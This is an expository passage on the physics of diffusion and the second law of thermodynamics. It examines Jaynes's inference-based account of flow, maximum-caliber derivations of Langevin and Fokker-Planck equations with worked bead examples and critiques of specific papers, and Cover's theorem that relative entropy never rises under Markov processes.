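The average is also the right quantity for a flow, and it can be far from the most probable value. Suppose someone released equal numbers of beads at −2 and +2 micrometres one second ago. For the beads now at 0.1, the most probable starting point is +2, which would make their average velocity −0.95 micrometres per second. But 40 percent of them came from −2, so their average starting point is 0.39 and their average velocity is actually −0.15. When the density changes gradually, as in Jaynes's sugar, the average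 and most probable starting points agree.

Probability theorists have a general version of the result. Let b be the drift with which particles leave a point, and b* the average velocity with which they arrived there. Then

b* = b − 2D ∂ ln p/∂x.

*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) traces the formula to work by Edward Nelson in 1967. *Reverse-time diffusion equation models* (Anderson, 1982) showed that most diffusion processes have a counterpart that runs backwards in time.

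The formula follows from running a film of the particles backwards. The reversed particles also diffuse, with the same D, but their drift is −b*. Both films show the same densities in opposite order, so there are two Fokker-Planck equations for one p:

∂p/∂t = −∂(bp)/∂x + D ∂²p/∂x²,

−∂p/∂t = ∂(b*p)/∂x + D ∂²p/∂x².

Adding them shows that (b − b*)p and 2D ∂p/∂x have the same slope everywhere. If there are no particles far away, the two quantities are equal, which is the formula. In two or three dimensions, this argument allows an extra circulating term, which *Deterministic Decomposition of Stochastic Generative Dynamics* (2026) sets to zero. Bayes's rule gives the average earlier position directly, so it does not allow this extra term.

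For the beads, b is zero and b* is −2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.1 micrometres per second. Jaynes's centred velocity is the average of the two, −0.05, so his answer is exactly right.

### What breaks the symmetry

Jaynes drew a broad conclusion from this small calculation: "It is not the dynamics, but the prior information, that breaks the symmetry". If that were so, the direction of diffusion, an everyday irreversible process, would come from inference.

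The flow doesn't depend on anyone's information. Sugar in solution rotates the polarisation of light by an angle proportional to its concentration, so a chemist can measure how the sugar spreads out. If she wrongly believes that the sugar is already uniform, she will predict no flow but measure one. She will then learn that the density was uneven, which is a fact about the solution and the cause of the flow.

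The calculation also doesn't need Bayes's rule. Jaynes wrote that direct attempts to find the flow at the present time give zero, and that Einstein had to reason indirectly. But in 1908, in *Theory of Brownian Motion*, Einstein counted the molecules crossing a plane, assuming that every molecule jumps a distance Δ in time τ, half of them each way. The net number crossing is ½Δ(ν₁ − ν₂), where ν₁ and ν₂ are the concentrations on the left and right. In the row of cells, 50 beads cross from the middle to the right and 55 cross back, a net flow of 5 per second to the left. Jaynes's formula gives the same number, 100 beads per micrometre times 0.05 micrometres per second. With so many molecules, P(z | x) is the fraction of those now at x that came from z, whether or not it is also somebody's degree of belief.

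The more serious difficulty is that someone who knows only the past and present densities can't infer the direction of the flow. Suppose we hold the counts in the row of cells at 90, 100 and 110 by adding beads at the dense end and removing them at the thin end. If a film of this is played backwards, the counts are the same at every moment, but the beads move from thin to dense.

*Tunneling in double-well potentials within Nelson's stochastic mechanics* (2025), which treats quantum motion as diffusion, makes the same point mathematically. Reversing time changes the sign of the average velocity v but not the density n, so v = −D d ln n/dx can't hold in both directions of time.

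The two films differ in the rule for the next hop. In the forward film, a bead in the middle cell hops left or right with equal probability, whatever the densities. In the reversed film, 55 of the 100 beads in that cell hop towards the denser side, although equal numbers arrived from each side. Jaynes put the forward rule into his calculation as the bell curve for moving from z to x. Because mechanics is time-symmetric, he could equally have made the backward estimate symmetric and shifted the forward one, and he would then have found sugar flowing towards higher concentration.

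His choice is right for real solutions, but it is an assumption about how the impacts of water molecules relate to the sugar's past and future. It resembles Boltzmann's assumption that molecules about to collide have unrelated velocities. As with the urns, it would be wrong to apply it to the past of a density bump that had built up by chance in a very old solution.

Diffusion can run uphill, toward higher concentration, if the steps have the right bias, and computers now simulate this routinely. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the method, which many image generators use. Training adds random noise to pictures until only noise remains, and a neural network learns the gradient of the log density at each stage. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise and follows the backward equation. The simulated points gather into a structured pattern because each step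 includes a push that depends on the density, unlike the steps of a sugar molecule in dilute solution.

Outside forces also affect the flow. Suppose the beads are heavy enough to sink at 0.05 micrometres per second, with x increasing downwards. They settle into a steady state in which d ln n/dx = b/D = 0.1 per micrometre. One second from now, a bead at x will on average be 0.05 micrometres lower. Its average position one second ago was x − 0.05 + 0.1, which is also 0.05 micrometres lower. The average velocity is therefore zero, although the same gradient caused a flow in the first example. Jaynes could count the bead's weight as prior information, but it is information about the dynamics.

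He acknowledged that the dynamics determine σ², but his calculation leaves out the physics needed to find its value. In *Theory of Brownian Motion*, Einstein balanced the osmotic force, which pushes dissolved molecules from high to low concentration, against the drag of the liquid. This gave D = kT/γ, so temperature and friction set the speed of the flow.

Jaynes's argument explains well why there is a flow when no molecule prefers either direction. More of the molecules at a point have come from the crowded side, and anyone estimating where they came from has to allow for that. The argument also shows exactly where a wrong assumption about the density would enter the calculation.

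Price also applied the method to concentrated mixtures, where molecules obstruct one another and the density gradient alone no longer drives the flow. The flow depends instead on the gradient of the *chemical potential*, the free energy that one more molecule would add. When Price included this and considered one component at a time, he recovered several formulas that engineers already use for solvents in polymers. But these formulas violate required conditions over part of the concentration range, because they ignore how the motion of one component constrains the others. He then applied Bayes's rule to the components' joint motion, with those constraints included, and got a new formula. It fits some liquids well and fails badly for others, which he attributes largely to molecules clustering together. He used the same rule in every version, and each improvement came from including another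 fact about the liquid.

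## Deriving random motion and rising entropy from maximum caliber

To calculate the flow of sugar, Jaynes had to assume that the water knocks a molecule left as often as right. *Maximum caliber*, which he proposed in 1980, offers a way to infer such rules of motion by applying the maximum entropy rule to whole paths.

### The entropy of a set of paths

Make a list of every path Γ that a system could follow between two times, and give each a prior probability q(Γ). Many probability distributions p(Γ) will fit the averages we know. Maximum caliber selects the one with the greatest path entropy,

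−Σ p(Γ) ln[p(Γ)/q(Γ)].

Suppose the known average belongs to some quantity F(Γ), such as the number of hops along a path or the heat it carries. Lagrange's method then gives

p(Γ) = q(Γ) exp(−γF(Γ))/Z,

where the known average determines γ and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the canonical distribution with paths in place of states and F in place of energy.

For example, a bead sits in a row of cells, and each second it hops left, hops right or stays. Over two seconds it has nine possible paths, which we treat as equally likely beforehand. We know only that it makes one hop on average in that time. Each hop multiplies a path's probability by the same factor w = exp(−γ). One path has no hops, four have one and four have two, so Z = 1 + 4w + 4w² = (1 + 2w)². The average number of hops is 4w/(1 + 2w), which equals 1 when w is 1/2. The bead therefore stays put throughout with probability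 1/4, and follows each one-hop path with probability 1/8 and each two-hop path with probability 1/16.

These probabilities describe a bead that each second stays put with probability 1/2 and hops each way with probability 1/4, whatever it did the second before. We did not assume that the steps are independent or that left and right are equally likely. Both follow from the lack of any information to the contrary, as the independence of the two atoms did under MaxEnt. If we also knew that the bead tends to repeat its last hop, as a real bead does for about 40 billionths of a second, the method would make the steps correlated. *Maximum Caliber* gives the general result that if we know how often the system goes from each state to each other state in one step, the process with the greatest caliber is a Markov process.

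### From a constraint to an entropy law

Davis and González (2015), in *Hamiltonian formalism and path entropy maximization*, made the boldest claim for the method. From limited information about a moving particle, they concluded that missing information about it never decreases. They said that their results did not depend on any physical assumptions, and that the second law is "a fundamental property of plausible inference".

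They suppose that we know the average of some function f of the particle's position x and velocity v at every moment. With all paths equally likely beforehand, maximum caliber gives

probability of a path = exp(−A/α)/Z, where A = ∫ L dt and L = αλ(t) f(x, v, t).

Here λ(t) is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint at time t. The constant α has units of energy times time, which makes the exponent a pure number. In mechanics, L is called a Lagrangian and A an action. *Action principle and Jaynes' guess method* (2004) had already derived exponential weights of this kind by assuming that the action characterises a path.

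The most probable path is the one with the least action. It obeys the Euler-Lagrange equation,

∂L/∂x = d/dt (∂L/∂v),

which is Newton's second law when L is kinetic energy minus potential energy. González Diaz, Davis and Curilef (2020) turned this into a numerical method that solves equations of motion by sampling paths at random.

Other paths depart from the equation. Call the departure ε(t) = ∂L/∂x − d/dt(∂L/∂v) the *residual force*. In the Newtonian case, it is the outside force minus mass times acceleration. Since the path probability is exp(−A/α)/Z, integration by parts shows that, for any quantity W that depends on the path,

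⟨δW/δx(t)⟩ = (1/α) ⟨W ε(t)⟩,

where δ/δx(t) means the rate of change when the path shifts slightly at time t. Choosing W = 1 shows that the residual force averages zero. Choosing W = ε(t′) gives its correlation between two times:

⟨ε(t) ε(t′)⟩ = α ⟨δ²A/δx(t)δx(t′)⟩.

(The 2015 text mistakenly has 1/α instead of α, but this doesn't affect the result.) The right side is zero unless t = t′, so Davis and González set it equal to 2R(t) δ(t − t′), where δ(t − t′) is the delta function, a spike of zero width and unit area. A random force with this correlation is *white noise*, whose value at one moment is unrelated to its value at any other. Davis and González call white noise an "inevitable requirement" for anyone who has only moment-by-moment information about position and velocity.

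The rest of the argument is standard. Define the momentum p = ∂L/∂v and the energy function H(x, p) = pv − L. The particle then obeys Hamilton's equations with white noise added to the force, which is a Langevin equation. The corresponding Fokker-Planck equation for the probability density P(x, p, t) is

∂P/∂t + {P, H} = R ∂²P/∂p²,

where {P, H} = (∂P/∂x)(∂H/∂p) − (∂P/∂p)(∂H/∂x). The noise spreads the momentum as diffusion spreads a bead's position. If R is zero, the equation reduces to the one for an isolated system, and Liouville's theorem holds.

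### The rate at which entropy rises

The entropy in question is S = −∫ P ln P dx dp, the missing information about position and momentum. Differentiating it gives

dS/dt = −∫ (∂P/∂t)(ln P + 1) dx dp = −∫ (∂P/∂t) ln P dx dp,

because the total probability stays at 1. Inserting the Fokker-Planck equation splits this into a mechanical part and a noise part.

The mechanical part is ∫ {P, H} ln P dx dp. Since ln P times any derivative of P is the same derivative of g = P ln P − P, this equals ∫ {g, H} dx dp. Integrating by parts moves the derivatives from g onto H:

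∫ {g, H} dx dp = −∫ g (∂²H/∂x∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂x) dx dp = 0.

This is the cancellation that proves Liouville's theorem. For the noise part, we integrate by parts once in p:

dS/dt = −R ∫ ln P (∂²P/∂p²) dx dp = R ∫ (∂ln P/∂p)(∂P/∂p) dx dp = R ⟨(∂ln P/∂p)²⟩.

The last step uses ∂P/∂p = P ∂ln P/∂p. The result is R times an average of squares. It can't be negative, so S never falls. The calculation assumes only that P vanishes quickly enough at large x and p.

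So the step from the Fokker-Planck equation to rising entropy is sound. Davis and González stress that R need not describe a physical disturbance and may stand for information the observer lacks. Whether inference alone proves the law then depends on whether inference produces white noise, and a particle with no forces on it is enough to test that.

### A free particle

Let L = mv²/2, so that the known quantity is the average kinetic energy at each moment. Divide time into short steps Δt, during which the particle moves by Δx. The action is the sum of m(Δx)²/(2Δt), and the path probability is a product of one factor for each step:

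exp[−m(Δx)²/(2αΔt)].

Each factor is a bell curve with variance αΔt/m, and the steps are independent, so the variance of the position after time t is αt/m. This is Brownian motion with D = α/(2m). Luiz, Souza and colleagues (2026) give the same relation in *Stochastic dynamics from maximum entropy in action space*.

The equation derived by Davis and González behaves differently. For a free particle, it makes the rate of change of momentum pure white noise, so the momentum's variance grows as 2Rt. A particle that starts at rest at a known point then has a position variance of

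2Rt³/(3m²).

No choice of R makes a quantity proportional to t³ equal to one proportional to t.

The mistake is in the correlation of the residual force. Here ε = −m dv/dt, and the second derivative of the action is −m δ″(t − t′), where δ″ is the second derivative of the delta function. So

⟨ε(t) ε(t′)⟩ = −αm δ″(t − t′).

Davis and González were right that this correlation vanishes whenever t and t′ differ. But it need not be a multiple of the delta function, because the derivatives of a delta function also vanish then.

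Over successive short time steps Δt, the particle's average velocities are independent, each with variance α/(mΔt), and the residual force is −m/Δt times the change from one velocity to the next. When one velocity happens to be high, the change into it is positive and the change out of it is negative, so neighbouring residual forces have a correlation coefficient of −1/2, rather than the zero of white noise. The residual forces therefore cancel, and the momentum has the same spread at the end as at the start, whereas white-noise forces would accumulate.

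In the true path distribution, the missing information about position grows by half a bit each time the elapsed time doubles. Under the derived equation, the missing information about position and momentum together grows by 2 bits per doubling. So the free particle doesn't contradict the conclusion that entropy rises, but the proposed proof reaches that conclusion through an equation that doesn't describe the particle.

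The same problem arises for a general L, not only for free particles, because the correlation contains the average of ∂²L/∂v² multiplied by −α δ″. The noise is white only if this term vanishes, which requires L to be at most linear in the velocity. But then p = ∂L/∂v doesn't contain the velocity, so the next step of the derivation, constructing H(x, p), is impossible.

Maximum caliber can produce this Langevin equation from different information. If we know the average square of the residual force ε at each moment, the path probability is proportional to exp[−∫ ε²/(4R) dt], and the force is white noise of strength R. But this information is about acceleration, and Davis and González did not assume it.

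### The same constraint, three answers

A year later, González and Davis (2016), in *Liouville's Theorem from the Principle of Maximum Caliber in Phase Space*, started from a known average action and derived an equation with no noise term at all, under which entropy stays constant. A free particle that starts with a known position and momentum would never become uncertain. The table compares the results for a particle that starts at rest, with α and R chosen so that it typically wanders one micrometre in the first second:

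| Source of the prediction | Variance of position | Typical distance after 1 second | After 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path distribution itself | αt/m | 1 micrometre | 10 micrometres |
| Langevin equation of 2015 | 2Rt³/(3m²) | 1 micrometre | 1,000 micrometres |
| Liouville equation of 2016 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2016 derivation also contains a false identity. It extends the integration by parts to momentum and concludes that, for any W, ⟨δW/δp(t)⟩ is proportional to ⟨W(dx/dt − ∂H/∂p)⟩. The definition of p makes dx/dt equal to ∂H/∂p on every path, so the right side is always zero, but the left side isn't zero when W is the momentum itself.

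An observer who knows the mechanics exactly assigns a system constant entropy, by Liouville's theorem, unless she discards information. *Macroscopic time evolution and MaxEnt inference for closed systems with Hamiltonian dynamics* (2010) takes the approach of discarding information and describes irreversibility as a gradual loss of information about the possible microstates. In this approach, the loss has to come from giving up statistical correlations.

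### Potential energy with the wrong sign

The least-action step also has a weakness when forces act. Because L is kinetic minus potential energy, the weight exp(−A/α) makes a path more probable the more time it spends where potential energy is high, whereas real particles in a warm liquid spend more time where it is low.

For a weight on a spring, this bias can grow so strong that the paths have no valid probability distribution. The potential energy rises as the square of the displacement, so if both ends of the path are fixed and the time between them exceeds half a period, wide enough swings make the action arbitrarily negative. No path then has the least action or the highest probability, and the probabilities can't add up to 1.

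The sign also matters in *Newtonian Dynamics from the principle of Maximum Caliber* (González, Davis and Gutiérrez, 2014), which assumes that we know a particle's mean squared step at each time and how likely it is to be in each place. The paper derives Newton's second law as a statement about averages, with the mass and the potential energy coming from Lagrange multipliers, and suggests using the law for ecological and financial systems too. Its "potential energy" is highest where the constraint favours the particle, so a bead that stays near the centre of a trap would be at the maximum. The equation has the form of Newton's law, but its potential isn't the one a physicist would measure.

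### A trap that tightens

We can test the conclusion by experiment without working through the derivation. A focused laser beam holds a bead in water, and the bead jitters within about 100 nanometres of the centre. An experimenter slowly raises the laser's power until the jitter is only 50 nanometres wide. The squared distance from the centre is a function of position, and its average is known at each moment, so this average is the kind of information Davis and González allow. Combined with the constraint on kinetic energy, it gives a valid path distribution.

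In that distribution, the position spread halves while the velocity spread for a given time step stays the same, so missing information about the bead falls by one bit. This contradicts the claim that missing information can't fall under any constraints on position and velocity. It doesn't violate the second law, because the bead isn't isolated.

The free-particle check concerns the September 2015 preprint, which still contains "FIXME" just before the derivation of the entropy formula. The abstract of the journal version of *Hamiltonian formalism and path entropy maximization* (2015) still refers to "arbitrary instantaneous constraints", the Langevin equation and an entropy that never decreases. The trap example directly contradicts that abstract, so correcting the intermediate steps could not make the result hold in full generality.

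### Fixing the mean and variance of a step

Other derivations of the Fokker-Planck equation from path entropy succeed because their constraints include more information. Levine and Berrondo (1977), in *An information theoretic derivation of the fokker-planck equation*, derived it for motion governed by two moments (averages such as a mean and a mean square). Hermann Haken's derivation, published in 1986, also fixes first and second moments.

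The core of the idea takes two lines. Suppose we know that a particle at x will move in the next short time dt by b(x) dt on average, with variance 2D dt. Among all distributions with a given mean and variance, the bell curve has the greatest entropy. So the step is

dx = b(x) dt + √(2D dt) g,

with g a random number from the standard bell curve. This is the Langevin equation for a bead in water, and the Fokker-Planck equation follows from it. Inference supplies the bell shape and the independence of successive steps. The drift b and the diffusion coefficient D come from somewhere else, as does the assumption that the variance is proportional to dt. If the variance were proportional to dt², as it is for a coasting bead, independent steps would add up to no spreading at all as dt shrank.

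Pachter and Dill (2022), in *Non-Equilibrium Statistical Physics Beyond the Ideal Heat Bath Approximation*, infer the drift as well. They fix three things: the equilibrium distribution P(x), the equal frequency of each step and its reverse in equilibrium, and a mean squared step of 2Dε in a short time ε. Maximising the caliber then makes the probability of a step from x to x + Δ equal to

√[P(x + Δ)/P(x)] × (bell curve in Δ with variance 2Dε).

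For small Δ, the square root is about 1 + ½Δ d ln P/dx, which tilts the bell curve towards places the particle visits more often. The average step is ½ × 2Dε × d ln P/dx, so the drift is D d ln P/dx. The same square root appears in a formula in *Maximum Caliber* for the rates at which a molecule changes shape. The physicist Purushottam Dixit and his colleagues checked that formula on small peptides and gene networks.

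For the sinking beads treated earlier with Jaynes's method, d ln n/dx is 0.1 per micrometre and D is 0.5 square micrometres per second. The formula therefore gives a drift of 0.05 micrometres per second, which is the speed at which they sink.

The method gives the same answer for the weightless beads whose counts somebody holds at 90, 100 and 110, but that answer is wrong. These beads have the same density profile and D, but their actual drift is zero. Steps towards the thin end outnumber their reverses, so the assumption of reversibility fails. A user who knows about the flow has to add it to the constraints, but a user who knows only the density cannot tell which case applies.

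| What the user supplies | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared step proportional to time | Makes the motion diffuse and sets its speed | Measurement, or the liquid's temperature and friction |
| Equilibrium distribution | Sets the drift | The energy of each state and the temperature |
| Equal frequency of each step and its reverse | Rules out a steady flow | Mechanics, plus the absence of anything driving the system |
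| Uniform prior over steps | Keeps D the same everywhere | A judgement that no place favours large steps |

Davis and González later separated the general mathematics from the information about a particular system. *Probabilistic inference for dynamical systems*, by Davis, González and Gutiérrez, derives the continuity equation, which expresses the conservation of probability, from probability theory and the concept of a path. It uses maximum caliber to add the information about the particular system. It then derives the Fokker-Planck equation from a master equation, which lists the rates of jumps between states, in the limit of small jumps.

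### The case for a general principle

Pachter and colleagues call maximum caliber a procedure for making models, in which the user supplies the possible states, the prior and the constraints. They don't claim that it proves the second law. The physicist Hugo Touchette wrote that no general principle gives the distribution of a system's states away from equilibrium, and they argue that maximum caliber fills this gap. Earlier candidates, such as the rule that entropy production takes its smallest or largest possible value, fail for the Schlögl model, a chemical reaction with two stable states.

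The main evidence offered for maximum caliber is the range of known results it recovers, including Onsager's reciprocal relation. Near equilibrium, a temperature difference can drive a flow of particles and a density difference can drive a flow of heat, and the coefficients for these two effects are equal. In *Maximum Caliber*, the coefficients are second derivatives of ln Z with respect to the same two Lagrange multipliers, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The equality also requires that paths in equilibrium be as likely as their reversals, which is a fact about mechanics.

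The method also predicts fluctuations that Fick's law leaves out. Suppose a cell with 60 molecules adjoins one with 40, and each molecule crosses to the other cell with probability 0.1 in each step. On average, 6 cross one way and 4 the other, a net flow of 2. The variance of the net flow is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9, so its standard deviation is 3. In about one step in five, more molecules move towards the crowded cell than away from it. Experiments on small numbers of particles have found the bell-shaped spread of flows that the method predicts. But assuming that molecules hop independently gives the same numbers, so the agreement supports that assumption and doesn't test maximum caliber separately.

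*Teaching the Principles of Statistical Dynamics* derives Fick's law this way for students, but concedes that interpreting such methods as prediction rather than physics "is controversial". Pachter and colleagues rely on Shore and Johnson's theorem to settle the matter. Uffink's objection to the theorem's requirement about independent systems applies here too, because that requirement is why the two-second bead has no memory.

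### Which constraints to use

The hardest practical problem is knowing when the list of constraints is complete. Pachter and colleagues give the example of two balls falling through liquids at the same average speed. One falls through a thicker liquid, under a larger force, and gives off more heat. The average speed can't distinguish the two cases, so the user also has to specify the heat as a constraint. *Maximum Caliber* acknowledges that too little is known about which constraints suit systems that constantly give off heat. It cites a 2016 paper by Jack and Evans, who argued that selecting paths only by their average current leaves out dissipation.

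Defenders reply that a wrong prediction shows a constraint was missing and doesn't discredit the method. That is fair for a method of reasoning, and Jaynes gave similar advice about unexpected falls in entropy. But it also means the method alone can't guarantee that any particular prediction about matter will be right, including a prediction that entropy rises.

Pachter and Dill show how much the physical inputs matter when the surrounding liquid can't absorb heat without limit. They consider a particle that a constant force pulls through a finite bath, and let s be the particle's heat capacity divided by the bath's. Measure speeds in units of the typical thermal speed, and let f be the average speed the particle would have in an infinite bath. Its average speed in the finite bath is then about

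f − sf(2 + f²).

The variance of its speed also shrinks, and at high force the formula gives a negative value. Pachter and Dill take this as a sign of a phase transition, beyond which no steady motion is possible.

The formulas don't support that reading. For s = 0.01, the variance reaches zero at f = 17, but the average speed reaches zero at f = 9.9 and is negative beyond that, so the particle would move against the pull. Both formulas keep only terms proportional to s, and they fail when the correction becomes as large as the quantity it corrects. If we leave the correction in the exponent, where Pachter and Dill first derived it, the average speed at f = 10 is about 6.8 and the variance is positive at every force. The drag does grow faster than the speed, but there is no breaking point.

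### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use maximum caliber or its relatives to build models, with their assumptions stated openly. Luiz and colleagues assign probabilities to values of the action instead of to individual paths. Their prior is a density of states, which measures how many paths reach a given point with a given action. For Brownian motion, they derive this density from random collisions between the particle and the molecules of the bath, so the randomness enters before they maximise entropy. With that prior, they recover ordinary diffusion. They also get a version compatible with relativity, unlike the usual description, which lets particles travel faster than light.

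*Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* (2026) measures path entropy relative to a "doldrum" process in which every transition has the same rate. The Lagrange multipliers then act as forces that push a molecular machine away from that idle state. Choosing a different reference process would give different forces for the same machine.

*Surprisal analysis of dissipative Fokker-Planck dynamics* (2025) starts from the Fokker-Planck equation and uses maximum entropy to solve it. The constraints that work are time-dependent constants of the motion, which must be found from the dynamics. When no exact solution exists, the method still gives a close numerical approximation. For particles that escape over a high barrier between two wells, it correctly predicts the fraction that ends up in each.

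*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) notes that known couplings between information and heat, such as those in Szilard's engine, complicate Jaynes's view of his theory as information theory applied to physics.

The Fokker-Planck equation can be derived without inference. *Derivation of Fokker-Planck equation and its entropy production* (2026) divides the possible states into small cells and chooses the rates of jumping between them. One part of each rate is proportional to the variance of the motion and inversely proportional to the square of the cell width. For the bead in water, with cells one micrometre wide, that part is half a jump per second in each direction. Shrinking the cells gives the Fokker-Planck equation and formulas for the entropy that the system produces and the entropy that flows out of it. For an isolated system, the equation gives rising entropy, which follows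 from the chosen jump rates without reference to anyone's information.

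## Where friction and heat enter the theorem

In the Langevin equation that Davis and González derived, random forces push a particle and no friction slows it. Missing information about the particle can then only grow. By their formula for how averages change, the particle's mean energy also rises for as long as the noise lasts, at the rate R/m, where R is the strength of the noise and m is the mass.

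Without drag, random blows from the water would add kT to the plastic bead's energy every 40 billionths of a second, and after one microsecond the bead would jitter as if it were at 15,000 kelvin. Real beads stay at the water's temperature because drag removes energy as fast as the blows add it.

### A hot bead cools down

Let g be the rate at which drag removes the bead's momentum, 25 million per second for this bead, and consider its momentum p in one direction:

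dp/dt = −gp + ξ(t).

The noise adds 2R to the variance of p per unit time, and the drag removes 2g times the variance, so the variance settles at R/g. A body at temperature T has an average kinetic energy of ½kT in each direction, which makes the variance mkT. The noise strength must therefore be R = gmkT. This relation holds because the same water molecules cause both drag and noise; a rule of inference alone would allow any values of R and g.

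The Fokker-Planck equation for the momentum is

∂P/∂t = g ∂(pP)/∂p + gmkT ∂²P/∂p².

The noise term raises the entropy S = −k ∫ P ln P dp, as it did without friction. The drag term contributes

−g ∫ [∂(pP)/∂p] ln P dp = g ∫ p (∂P/∂p) dp = −g,

after one integration by parts for each equals sign. So

(1/k) dS/dt = −g + gmkT ⟨(∂ln P/∂p)²⟩.

The drag squeezes all possible momenta towards zero, and the entropy falls when this squeezing outpaces the spreading. For a bell curve with variance s, the average of the squares is 1/s, so the right-hand side becomes g(mkT/s − 1), which is negative when s is greater than mkT.

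Suppose the bead starts hot, with a momentum variance of 4mkT, and cools until the variance is mkT. The entropy of a bell curve with variance s is ½k ln s plus a constant, so the bead's entropy falls by ½k ln 4 = 0.693k. Its average kinetic energy falls from 2kT to ½kT. The water receives the difference, 1.5kT, as heat, so its entropy rises by 1.5k and the total entropy rises by 0.807k.

| Starting variance | Change in the bead's entropy | Change in the water's entropy | Total |
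|---|---|---|---|
| 4mkT | −0.693k | +1.500k | +0.807k |
| mkT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mkT/4 | +0.693k | −0.375k | +0.318k |

The total can't fall from any starting distribution. The water's entropy changes at the rate of heat flow divided by T, and adding this to dS/dt gives

(1/k) × (rate of change of total entropy) = gmkT ⟨(∂ln P/∂p + p/mkT)²⟩.

This is again an average of squares. It vanishes only when P is the canonical distribution.

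The table's last column also has a meaning that doesn't involve heat. Let Q be the canonical distribution for the bead, exp(−E/kT)/Z, where E is its kinetic energy. The relative entropy of P to Q is

D(P‖Q) = ∫ P ln(P/Q) dp, so kD = −S + ⟨E⟩/T + k ln Z.

As the bead relaxes, kD falls by the rise in total entropy, which is the rise in S plus the energy lost divided by T. For the hot bead, D starts at ½(4 − 1 − ln 4) = 0.807 and ends at zero. Pachter and colleagues note that D also limits the work available from a system out of equilibrium. At 300 kelvin, the limit for the hot bead is 0.807kT, or 3.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

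### Two distributions under one rule

The fall in relative entropy doesn't depend on beads, drag or temperature. In *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?*, the information theorist Thomas Cover asked whether the second law is built into the physics of the universe or is a common property of random processes. He proved that for any Markov process, the relative entropy between any two distributions never rises.

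The proof only requires writing the same probability in two ways. Let p(x) and q(x) be two distributions over the present states, and let r(y|x) be the probability of moving from x to y in one step, which takes p to p′ and q to q′. The pair "x now, y next" has probability p(x)r(y|x) under the first distribution and q(x)r(y|x) under the second. Since r cancels, their ratio is p(x)/q(x), so the relative entropy between the two distributions over pairs is D(p‖q).

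By Bayes's rule, the same pair also has probability p′(y)p(x|y) under the first distribution and q′(y)q(x|y) under the second, where p(x|y) is the probability that the system came from x if it is now at y. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio this way gives

D(p‖q) = D(p′‖q′) + Σ p′(y) D(p(·|y)‖q(·|y)).

The last term is an average of relative entropies, so it can't be negative, and D(p′‖q′) is at most D(p‖q). The decrease is the average relative entropy between the retrodictions made from the two distributions. *Open Markov Processes and Reaction Networks* credits Dupuis and Fischer with a proof for processes in continuous time.

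If q is uniform over n states, then D(p‖q) = ln n − S/k, so the entropy S rises as D falls. Cover proved that entropy never falls, whatever the starting distribution, if and only if the uniform distribution is stationary. Otherwise q changes too, and a process that starts with all states equally likely begins at maximum entropy, which must fall as the process approaches another distribution.

The atom with two energy levels is an example. In equilibrium it is in the upper state with probability 1/4, and ε/kT = ln 3. Suppose that in each step an atom in the upper state drops with probability 0.3 and one in the lower state rises with probability 0.1. The equilibrium distribution is stationary, because 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 × 0.1. If the atom starts with equal probabilities, its entropy falls at every step, and so does its relative entropy to equilibrium:

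| Steps | Probability of the upper state | Entropy (units of k) | Relative entropy to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.673 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.641 | 0.020 |
| Many | 0.25 | 0.562 | 0 |

### Processing cannot add information

Relative entropy is the average logarithm of the factor by which an observation favours the true distribution over a rival. Transforming the data by a fixed rule, with or without randomness, can't increase relative entropy, so it can't make the data better at telling two hypotheses apart. Information theorists call this the *data-processing inequality*.

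Suppose the atom started in the upper state, and an observer wants to know whether it started in the upper or the lower one. If she first looks after one step, she gets 1.49 bits of evidence on average. If she first looks after two steps, she gets 0.50 bits, and after three, 0.18. The evidence shrinks because each step loses some of the information about the starting state.

Cover listed the related result that, in any Markov process, a person who sees only the present state becomes less certain, on average, about how the process started. If the atom was equally likely to start in either state, her uncertainty about its first state is 0.49k when she looks after one step and 0.62k after two. The limit is 0.69k, where she can infer nothing about the atom's first state from its present one.

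This inequality is the strongest candidate for a second law of pure inference. It does not require energies, temperatures or a decision about which old data to forget. It holds for every Markov process, and its proof uses only the rules of probability. It also covers the hot bead, whose own entropy falls. Some authors treat it as the general form of the second law. *Open Markov Processes and Reaction Networks* reports Merhav's argument that the thermodynamic law is a special case, and *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) presents the law as a simple conclusion about modelling data in sequence. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) proves the inequality as a "generalized second law" for Markov processes and then applies it to Langevin dynamics.

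But physics has to supply several things before the inequality applies to a gas or a bead.

One physical assumption in the theorem is the Markov property. The property holds for the exact microstate of an isolated gas, but the motion is then deterministic and invertible, so the relative entropy between two distributions stays constant. It falls only when the motion is random, as it is for a bead in water whose molecules nobody tracks. Cover called the Markov property a strong assumption and warned that lumping states together can destroy it. The spin echo is an example. Take one sample of spins just before the second pulse and another that has relaxed completely. Both have zero magnetisation, so the relative entropy between their distributions of magnetisation is zero. After the same pulse, the first sample gives an echo and the relaxed one doesn't, so the relative entropy has risen, which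 couldn't happen if magnetisation alone followed a Markov process.

The stationary distribution also comes from physics. It is uniform for an isolated system because of Liouville's theorem, and canonical for a bead in water, where it depends on the energies and the temperature.

The direction of time enters through the rule r. If we could run the theorem backwards, relative entropy would have to rise and fall at once. Cover explained that we can't because the two distributions share the forward rule but have different backward rules. If atoms start with equal probabilities of being in either state, 87.5 percent of those in the upper state one step later were there at the start. In equilibrium, the figure is 70 percent. Assuming that the shared rule is the forward one already picks out a direction of time, much as assuming a low-entropy past does for the universe.

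### A film and its reversal

Relative entropy to equilibrium doesn't account for all the heat that a driven system gives off. Suppose a steady force pushes a bead round a ring with three stopping places of equal energy. In each step the bead moves clockwise with probability 0.6, moves counterclockwise with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays. The stationary distribution is uniform. Once the bead's distribution has reached it, the entropy and the relative entropy stop changing, but the force keeps doing work and the bead keeps warming its surroundings.

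*Stochastic thermodynamics*, the study of heat and work in small fluctuating systems, handles such cases by comparing whole paths. Take a path x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. Its probability is

P_F = p₀(x₀) r(x₁|x₀) r(x₂|x₁) … r(xₙ|xₙ₋₁).

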